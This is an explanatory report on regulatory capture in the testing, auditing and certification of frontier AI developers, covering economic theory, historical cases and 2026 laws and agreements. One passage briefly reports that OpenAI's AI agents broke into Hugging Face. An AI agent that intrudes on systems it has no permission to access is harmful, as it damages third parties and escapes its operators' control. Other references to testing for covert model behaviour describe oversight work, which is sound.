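# Regulatory capture in the auditing and certification of AI developers

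## What regulatory capture is and who checks AI developers

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly steers its own oversight away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Economists developed the idea by studying American railways, trucking, airlines and banks, where public agencies set prices and decided which firms could enter the market. It applies equally to private overseers, such as an accounting firm that audits the company that hired it.

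Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They run much of the safety testing on those models themselves. Government institutes and a few small private organisations do the rest, and nearly all of them have access because a developer agreed to give it. This arrangement gives the developer a way to steer outside testers, but it isn't capture unless the steering happens repeatedly.

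### How an industry obtains the regulation it wants

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. His argument is now known as "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that the phrase does not appear in his article.

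One of his main examples was the US quota on oil imports, which by his figure raised the cost of petroleum products to Americans by $5 billion or more a year. That was about $25 for each of the roughly 200 million Americans at the time. Few people will spend an evening learning how oil quotas work to save $25. Anyone who did still couldn't vote on quotas alone, because elections are infrequent and each candidate supports many policies. The same billions were shared among far fewer oil companies, so those companies could easily justify spending on lobbyists, campaign contributions and help for a friendly party. A politician who turns down ten such industries faces ten well-funded efforts to elect someone more obliging, and can't make up the lost support from the scattered people who each dislike one of the ten policies.

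ProMarket (2021) traces the part of the argument about how groups organise to the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why small groups act together when large ones don't. Stigler was more tentative on this point than most retellings suggest. He conceded that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour, and offered the political advantage of concentrated industries as a plausible conjecture.

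Stigler's best evidence came from truck weight limits, which every American state had by the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and they influenced some of the rules. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, which gave the railways less to fear from trucks. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent support for the claim that organised interests shape rules, but the farmers were an interest too, and a public-spirited official would also have considered the quality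 of the roads. A second test, of when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, gave results that Stigler called "not robust".

The article's conclusion bears most directly on auditors. Economists had long denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency for railways and trucking, for favouring the railways. Stigler thought it was useless to preach to the commissioners. To get a different commission, he argued, reformers would have to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". The equivalent for someone assessing an AI auditor is to ask what keeps the auditor in business before asking whether its staff are honest.

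Applying the theory to AI safety checks requires some care because Stigler wrote about prices and market entry, where the cost to the public is small, certain and spread out. AI safety checks are meant to prevent harm that is uncertain but could be large. The public usually can't see these checks, whereas a motorist at least sees the price of petrol. The public's information problem is therefore worse than in Stigler's examples until something goes wrong. After a visible failure, a diffuse public can become attentive very quickly.

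### Why the industry doesn't get everything

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), the economist Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's sketch into a formal model. He showed that the cost of using the political process limits both the size of the winning group and how much it can gain, a result Stigler had treated only briefly. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, regulators want political support, which both producers and consumers can supply, so they settle at the point where favouring either side further would lose more support than it gained.

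A regulated price makes the logic concrete. Let $p$ be the price, $\pi(p)$ the industry's profit at that price, and $S(p, \pi)$ the regulator's political support, which falls as consumers pay more and rises as the industry earns more. The regulator does best where

$$S_\pi \cdot \pi'(p) = -S_p,$$

that is, where the support gained from a slightly richer industry just equals the support lost from slightly poorer consumers. Since consumers do object to higher prices, the right-hand side is positive, so $\pi'(p)$ must be positive as well: profit is still rising at the chosen price. The regulator stops short of the price that a monopolist would pick. Near that peak a small cut costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases consumers, so a regulator who gave the industry everything would be throwing away cheap support.

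On this view, capture is a matter of degree, and the degree changes with public attention. Something like this happened in 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, a move that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes to political pressure. If Peltzman is right, such concessions last only as long as the pressure behind them, which is a reason to write them into law or contract while public attention is still high.

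### Too weak, or too heavy for rivals

Regulatory capture takes two forms. In one, the industry makes oversight so weak that inspectors see, find or publish little. In the other, the rules are so burdensome that only established firms can comply with them.

Stigler emphasized how regulation keeps rivals out. He argued that a powerful industry would seek regulation rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it, while a licensing requirement keeps them away. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. He also cited an estimate that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its power to insure new banks to cut entry into commercial banking by 60 percent.

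Safety rules can have the same effect without anyone planning it. Peltzman's later examples, in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), are the requirement that drug companies prove new medicines safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose fixed costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. He presents these as side effects of rules that may well do good on balance. Such a side effect becomes capture only when incumbents push for the expensive version of a rule because it is expensive.

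In AI, reducing one form of capture can worsen the other. Making an audit stricter guards against weak oversight but raises its cost, which can keep smaller competitors out. A hypothetical mandatory audit costing $5 million would be a negligible expense for a company that has raised tens of billions of dollars, but it might bankrupt a start-up with thirty employees. Applying the rule only to companies or models above a certain size avoids most of this trade-off. The worst audit would be expensive enough to keep competitors out and too lenient to find anything. Because rules can hurt competitors, a company's support for them is weak evidence of its motives. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed two California laws from that year, one setting up a framework for independent verifiers and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. A company would back such laws whether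 it sincerely wanted scrutiny or expected to cope with the rules better than its rivals.

### Self-report, evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

People use these terms loosely, but the example of a new car illustrates the differences. Suppose the manufacturer gives the car's braking distance in a brochure and adds that its engineers crashed forty prototypes. This is a *self-report*, information that a company supplies about itself, and it may be true.

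An *evaluation* is a test that produces a measurement. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, describes a familiar example, in which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls and measures what happens to the dummies. Someone must then compare the measurement with a standard to decide whether the car passes.

In an *audit*, an outsider examines the company's claims or practices against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion. An auditor of the carmaker would check whether the forty crashes took place, whether the engineers left bad results out of the average, and whether the cars in the showroom have the brakes that the engineers tested. *Certification* is the formal statement that the car meets the standard, which dealers, insurers and buyers rely on instead of repeating the work. *Accreditation* is official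 recognition that the test laboratory or the auditor is competent and independent enough for the job.

Most outside work on AI models is evaluation, even when a press release calls it something more. *Assessor* is the neutral word for a body that does such work, whether or not the work amounts to an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most demanding definition of a full audit: outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. It grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the first, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second involves more access and covers the whole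 company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge the third and fourth levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A buyer who reads an assessment of a frontier developer today should therefore assume that a determined developer could have misled the assessor.

Several of that paper's contributors work for assessors, and its lead author works for AVERI, an organisation devoted to AI auditing. They have an interest in more demand for audits, which is a reason for caution about their recommendation that governments write auditing into public procurement, but it doesn't undermine the paper's definitions.

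Testing an AI model differs from crash-testing a car in two ways. A car stays the same after its crash test, but developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Unlike a car, an AI model can also do damage before it is released, while the developer is still training it or using it internally, and a test of the released product comes too late to prevent that.

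### Who checks frontier developers in December 2026

Developers' own teams are the first to test their models, and they probably do most of the testing. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, found in November 2026 that much of the testing remained inside the companies. Google DeepMind combines automated tests with red-teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI tests under its Preparedness Framework. This is a safety framework, meaning a developer's own published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Law has begun to affect this internal work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the "catastrophic" risks of California's frontier AI law and the "systemic" risks of the EU's AI Act, but the company still writes the document and runs the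 tests behind it.

Few private organisations assess AI models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers, concedes that not many outside organisations can do so rigorously. METR, a nonprofit and perhaps the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. It measures how long a task a model can complete on its own and has reviewed several of Anthropic's published risk reports. Apollo Research tests whether a model might work covertly against its developer's intentions. Irregular specialises in hacking risks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists it under its earlier name, Pattern Labs, as one of its outside testers, along with METR and Apollo.

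In November, OpenAI signed four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training, and ITPro reports that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish results, but serving the developer's staff first makes it resemble a specialist supplier more than an auditor.

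Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has started to receive employee-like access at the company, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also act as evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads Accenture's part of the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

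All of these assessors need an invitation from the developer. A developer can limit their access or do without them, as the Associated Press observes. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessor's team. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which the largest American developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is voluntary.

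Government bodies in Britain and the United States also need developers' consent to examine their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Voluntary testing can still be effective. In 2025 the American centre found two previously unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI published the episode itself. But a company has reason to welcome such a finding, since it can repair the product and take some credit. A finding that would delay a profitable release would be a harder test of the arrangement.

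The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has had a difficult year since. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the centre's staff had recently begun answering informally to the White House as well. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of plans to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there. None of this proves that the industry has captured the centre, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give it more money. CAISSI has also still published some guidance. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) recounts that in October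 it joined two security agencies in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents, including the use of independent external auditors.

In a separate American scheme, a 2026 executive order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide which models meet the threshold. Participating developers may then have to show such a model to the government up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake when the same official writes and applies the standard. The public also cannot read the wider framework for voluntary testing. The White House completed it in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models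 remains hidden* (2026). Insurers and buyers cannot rely on a test against a secret standard, whatever its value to the security services.

Unlike the other bodies that check AI developers, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, does not need the developers' consent. The AI Act lets it demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

Commercial certifiers check a company against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which OpenAI cites as an influence on its own framework. The certificate covers the company's management processes, such as who is responsible for assessing risks and how often they do it. It does not show that anyone has tested a particular model for dangerous abilities, though a customer could easily assume it does.

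| Who checks | What it does | Who lets it in | Does a law require the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | Test models and safeguards; write the safety framework | Already inside | Partly, in the EU and California |
| METR | Measures models' ability to work alone; reviews risk reports; assesses alignment and monitoring | The developer | No |
| Apollo Research | Tests for covert action against the developer's intentions | The developer | No |
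| Transluce | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | The developer | No |
| Goodfire | Analyses models' internal workings during training | The developer | No |
| Irregular | Tests for hacking risks | The developer | No |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Red-teams models and tests safeguards at Anthropic | The developer | No |
| AVERI | Works on how audits of developers should run | Needs no entry for this | No |
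| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and safeguards | The developer, by voluntary agreement | No |
| CAISSI (US) | Tests models for hacking, chemical and biological risks | The developer, by voluntary agreement | No |
| NSA (US) | Applies a classified test of hacking ability | The developer, if it takes part | No |
| EU AI Office | Demands documents; can evaluate models | The AI Act | Yes |
| Commercial certifiers | Check management processes against ISO 42001 | The company that wants the certificate | No |

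### What a checking arrangement has to settle

A legislator, a board or an insurer who wants something firmer than an invitation has a series of decisions to make, and the early ones limit the later ones:

1. What would count as evidence of capture, as opposed to an overseer that is short of money, mistaken, or honestly of the same opinion as the company.
2. How much of the developer's own rules and reports to accept without a check.
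3. Whether the developer's employees may do certification work on the regulator's behalf.
4. Who picks the auditor and who pays. The company usually does both, so anyone who objects has to name another source of money.
5. Whom the auditor may employ, including where those people worked before, where they may go next and what shares they hold.
6. What the audit covers, what the auditors may see, and what they may publish when the developer would prefer that they didn't.
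7. Who inspects the auditors, and who can take away their licence.
8. What happens after a bad finding: who has to act on it, by when, and what the developer loses by ignoring it.

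## How to tell capture from weakness, error and honest agreement

Suppose an outside assessor spends a month at an AI developer and publishes a report with no serious criticism. The developer may have steered the assessor. The assessor may have had too few staff to find anything, seen only what the developer chose to show, or made a mistake. Or the developer may have argued its case well and been right. All of these would produce the same report, but they call for different remedies. A bigger budget, for example, helps an understaffed assessor but does little for one that needs the developer's permission to come back.

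People often use the word "capture" without ruling out weakness, error or honest agreement. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, called it a "much-abused" idea and asked lawyers and policymakers to use it more rigorously.

### What a claim of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a standard of proof with three parts. Someone who alleges capture should:

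1. give an account of the public interest that is definite enough for evidence or argument to show it wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Without the first part, "captured" means little more than "made a decision I dislike". Carpenter and Moss don't say how to measure the public interest. An accuser could use what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or an economist's estimate of costs and benefits, as long as they state and defend the measure. This is somewhat easier with an audit, because the auditor has promised to apply a stated standard and an outsider can ask whether it did, but that doesn't help if the industry also wrote the standard.

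For the second part, finding that the industry gained isn't enough. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the American limits on cotton dust once they complied, and inferred that they now valued the limits as a barrier against newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits could also have lasted because American law is hard to change, or because the public liked them.

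The third part is the hardest to prove. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have since quoted this letter as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss note that it proves only that one interested observer expected them to. They compare such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which gives the police a reason to question the son but no grounds to convict him.

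Hardly any case meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls "exceptionally demanding". They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which let no new trunk airline into the market for decades, comes closest, but even there they find proof of the airlines' role elusive. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because they think false diagnoses are currently the more common mistake.

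That is a sensible trade for a scholar, but an insurer or a board faces different stakes. Anyone who publicly accuses an assessor of capture should have all three parts. A buyer can decline to rely on an audit because the developer chose and paid the auditor, without having any of the three, just as a judge steps aside from a relative's case before anyone has proved bias.

### Strong and weak capture

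Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture by how much damage it does. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the scheme or replace it entirely.

An imaginary inspection scheme costs $20 million a year and, without industry influence, prevents $100 million of damage, for a net benefit of $80 million. If the industry's influence halves what the inspectors catch, the scheme still prevents $50 million of damage and leaves the public $30 million better off, so the capture is weak. If the influence reduces what they catch to a tenth, the scheme prevents only $10 million of damage and leaves the public $10 million worse off, so the capture is strong.

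The distinction between weak and strong capture depends on results, not motives. Inspectors who cared only about pleasing the industry would still count as weakly captured if the public benefited overall. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and suspect that strong capture is far less common. ProMarket likewise holds that an agency's capture rarely justifies dismantling the rules it enforces.

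Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. This is the form of capture that matters most for audits of AI developers. Abolishing oversight is an especially poor remedy for it, because less oversight is what the firms wanted. Certification carries another danger, since customers and insurers who trust a certificate may stop doing their own checks. A lenient certificate can therefore leave them worse off than no certificate, even if it costs almost nothing to issue.

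### Four things that look like capture

An overseer that lacks money or skill should improve when its budget grows or its staff are trained. Its errors may also fall in both directions, some helping the company and some hurting it, but this is a less reliable sign because ignorance alone can make an inspector lenient. An inspector who can't follow a bank's loan records will often miss trouble and seldom report trouble that isn't there. The industry may also have caused the lack of money, and the record of who argued for and against the budget can help show whether it did. For example, OpenAI's call for more money for the American government's testing centre is evidence against the idea that the company wanted the centre too underfunded to work.

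Dependence on the industry for information is harder to spot, because an overseer can reason well from the company's facts and still reach the company's conclusion. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) uses the term "information management" for withholding what would hurt a company and publicising what flatters it. One expert interviewed for the paper gave the example of OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. The most direct check is to give the overseer a second source and see whether its conclusion changes. It also matters whether the overseer asked for more information. An assessor that requested training records, was refused and reported the refusal was dependent on the developer. If the EU AI Office never used its legal power to demand documents, its dependence would need an explanation other than lack of access.

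Honest persuasion is common because developers know their own models best, and Wei and colleagues stress that regulators need some of that knowledge. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials it had hired. The officials gave useful information about cybercrime, mixed with points that suited the exchange. If an overseer publishes its reasons, an expert with no stake in the company can judge whether they are convincing. The overseer's record across many decisions is also evidence, because an overseer that weighs the company's arguments should sometimes reject them.

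Error differs from capture mainly in its pattern. Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens consistently or repeatedly, so a single bad audit is weak evidence of it. If each of an auditor's errors were equally likely to help or hurt the company, ten in a row would all help it only about once in a thousand times ($1/2^{10}$). Such a run would nearly rule out random mistakes, but the cause could still be ignorance. The auditor's response to learning of a mistake is also evidence, since someone who made it honestly has less reason to resist publishing a correction.

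### Bank supervisors who took turns

Leniency is difficult to measure because companies often choose their overseer. American banks do this by choosing a state or national charter, which is their licence to operate. A bank that expects trouble may prefer the gentler supervisor, who then oversees more of the troubled banks.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* by comparing the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave to the same bank, using examinations from 1996 to 2010. From the mid-1990s, the two supervisors took turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. The calendar largely determined whose turn it was, regardless of the bank's condition. Each examination produced a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

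Federal examiners were consistently harsher than state examiners. A switch from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of its own ratings over time. Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades, making 55 percent of the upgrades.

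Leniency isn't necessarily wrong, since the federal examiners may have been too strict. But states with a wider gap between the two supervisors also had more bank failures. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to fall into severe distress later. Agarwal and colleagues concede that these patterns don't prove leniency caused the failures. They also concede that the best number of troubled banks isn't zero, because an economy needs some risk-taking.

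They then tested three explanations for the gap, which they called control, confusion and corruption:

- Control means that state supervisors went easy on banks to protect the local economy. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap by around 50 percent, the largest effect they found.
- Confusion means a lack of resources or skill. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal ratings. Those with more examiners per bank were not.
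- Corruption, in their usage, includes capture by the banks. States with more convictions of corrupt officials were no more lenient, and states whose examiners more often moved on to jobs in finance were actually tougher.

The result about jobs is weaker than it looks, because Agarwal and colleagues used the share of examiners who later worked in finance as a sign of both the revolving door and skill. If good examiners are stricter and also more employable, the effect of skill could hide some favouritism towards future employers. State supervisors were also about 30 percent more lenient when a bank was one standard deviation larger. This fits capture, because larger banks pay the state supervisor more in fees, but larger banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand. The economists acknowledge that the finding fits all three explanations.

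The first draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) attributed part of the difference between states to regulatory capture. CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, wrote to object that the paper had no evidence for this. It added that state and federal examiners often work together, and that nobody should assume the harsher rating is correct. CSBS was defending its own members, but later drafts moved closer to its position on capture. The published version still finds a gap in ratings, but reports no support for regulators' self-interest, including the revolving door, as an explanation.

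By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a state supervisor who spares a bank to save local jobs isn't captured unless the bank worked to get that leniency, though the public may still bear the cost if the bank later fails. Someone who wanted to compare two AI assessors could have them take turns assessing the same developer on dates fixed in advance. This would show which assessor was more lenient, but finding out why would take separate evidence.

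### The regulator before Fukushima

One of the few official findings to use the term "regulatory capture" followed the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's parliament set up a ten-member commission, which held 900 hours of hearings and made nine visits to nuclear power plants. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission reported in 2012 that the relationship between NISA, the government regulator, and TEPCO, the plant's operator, amounted to regulatory capture.

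In the conclusion reprinted in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission called the disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It said the root causes lay in the organisational and regulatory systems, not in the competence of any individual.

This comes closer to meeting the standard than the banking study does. The commission gave an account of the public interest, treating safety from nuclear accidents as a right of the nation, and found that the regulators and TEPCO had betrayed that right. Collusion also implies that TEPCO took an active part. The commission also rejected the most obvious innocent explanation, that individuals were incompetent.

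World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* gives a different interpretation of the same report, in which the commission singled out no organisation and blamed Japanese culture itself. The two readings are compatible, but they differ on how much the company's influence mattered. If officials deferred to TEPCO because they would have deferred to any established institution, TEPCO needed to do less to get the treatment it did, and the case for capture is weaker. The commission was also judging in hindsight, and after an accident, a decision that seemed reasonable at the time can look like a favour.

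### What seventeen interviews can prove about AI policy

AI policy has had nothing comparable to the Diet's hearings, so researchers have asked people close to it. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts, mostly in the United States, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

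| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select information | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
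| Media capture | Sponsor coverage or cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay bodies that write technical standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can read | 1 |

Five other channels, including the revolving door and influence over private regulators such as auditors, each came up in three to six interviews.

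After seeing a list, more of these experts thought agenda-setting important (15) than donations (four), but that doesn't mean agenda-setting is more effective. The sample wasn't random, and an expert in Washington can see a dinner with lobbyists more easily than a private promise of a job. But outsiders can check some of what the experts described against public records. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. This supports what the experts said about advocacy, although a count of lobbyists doesn't measure what they obtained.

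Interviews like these can identify channels for an investigator to examine, but they can't establish that a particular company's pressure changed a particular rule, as the third part of the standard requires. The first part is also difficult in AI. The experts gave 14 different goals for regulation, and only preventing harm had wide support, in 15 interviews. Most of the experts didn't think that American AI policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that it was.

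### Did the developers capture California's auditor laws?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear about the technology. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers. He added that SB 53, a California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

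Sacks's charge follows Stigler's theory that established firms seek rules their rivals can't afford. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews expected the opposite problem, that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One economist thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a leading model costs a billion dollars. That is a fair point about direct rivals, but a start-up that builds on someone else's model doesn't pay for that training and could still struggle to pay for compliance.

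The opposite charge is that companies back laws that require too little of them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, since it then avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. If so, both charges could be true of the same law. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

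The two California laws that Anthropic and OpenAI backed in 2026, SB 813 on independent audits and AB 1405 on the register of auditors, are a good case for the three-part standard.

The first part, an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, is in the public record. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the laws' aim as preventing AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said California could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework". This account would be wrong if, for instance, independent auditors never found anything that the developers had missed.

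The record doesn't meet the second part. The governor's office called the laws the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, so compared with having no such law, they move policy towards the stated public interest, at least on paper. A critic could choose a different baseline, such as a stricter bill that the legislature would have passed without the companies' involvement, but would need the successive drafts and evidence of who asked for each change.

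The third part is only half met. Both companies acted openly, and their support suggests that they wanted the laws to pass. It doesn't show that they wanted to weaken oversight or burden smaller rivals, or that they changed a clause or a vote. Sacks's suspicion, the opposite suspicion and the possibility that the companies meant what they said are all plausible on this evidence.

The companies' private letters to legislators would be better evidence than their endorsements, particularly if the letters asked for something different. Their conduct from now on would also be better evidence, because Carpenter and Moss's definition covers how officials apply a law as well as what it says. If the companies lobby for lenient audit standards, or try to keep strict auditors off the register, and California gives way, that would begin to supply the evidence of capture that is now missing.

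## How far to rely on developers' own rules and reports

In California and the EU, frontier developers now write much of the standard that an auditor would hold them to, and they supply most of the information about whether they have met it.

### Developers write the rules that the law enforces

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models and the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous. The company sets those thresholds itself. The framework must also describe how the company uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the company to use any.

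A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. But a developer can change its framework without any official's approval, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Suppose a framework promises to stop training a model until certain safeguards are ready. A company that keeps training without them breaks the law unless it first deletes the promise and then publishes its reasons on time.

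In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Under the old policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones determine the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. Critics concluded that companies abandon voluntary pledges once keeping them becomes a disadvantage, and Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

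Anthropic's argument is serious, and a company can't foresee its competitors' behaviour when it writes a pledge. But any developer could make the same argument once its pledge began to cost it money, so an insurer or a buyer should read such a pledge as a statement of current intentions. The new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports. Outsiders can at least examine those, whereas nobody could test the pledge to pause until Anthropic had to keep it.

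Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks may also lead them to write weaker ones. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab makes this argument about New York's RAISE Act, which takes a similar approach to California's. A company that promises little can comply easily while giving the public little assurance. She proposes that outsiders judge whether the framework is adequate, as well as whether the company follows it, but concedes that no authoritative standard for adequacy exists yet.

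The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers less discretion. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. They still write their own frameworks and decide how much risk is acceptable, but the Code lists four risks that all of them must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories are also expected to bring in independent external evaluators unless, for example, they cannot find qualified ones.

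Companies are also well placed to influence Europe's more detailed technical standards. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, drafts the standards for "high-risk" AI systems such as recruitment software. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half of the 143 committee members it counted worked for companies or consultancies. Like the count of AI lobbyists in Washington, this shows that companies had the opportunity to shape the rules, but not what they obtained.

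### When it pays a company to report

However good its framework, a developer still has to admit when something goes wrong. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this decision in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Let $p$ be the chance that the authorities catch a violation the company keeps quiet about, $F$ the penalty if they do, and $r$ the cost of reporting it. A company that cares only about money reports when

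$$r < pF.$$

Kaplow and Shavell recommended that people who report their own violations pay a fine slightly below $pF$, the probability of being caught multiplied by the fine for those who are caught. Breaking the law then costs almost as much as before, so deterrence barely changes, but the state no longer has to spend money finding the people who come forward.

Suppose a developer has an incident that SB 53 requires it to report, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the state would otherwise find out. The maximum penalty is $1 million, so the expected penalty for not reporting is at most $100,000, and the developer will report only if reporting costs less than that. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which would have made the expected penalty as high as $1 million. Even for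 a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

For most developers, bad publicity would cost far more than the fine. Let $D$ be what the company loses in customers and goodwill when it discloses an incident itself, and $X$ what it loses if someone else exposes it. If the report has no other cost, it pays when $D < p(F + X)$, or

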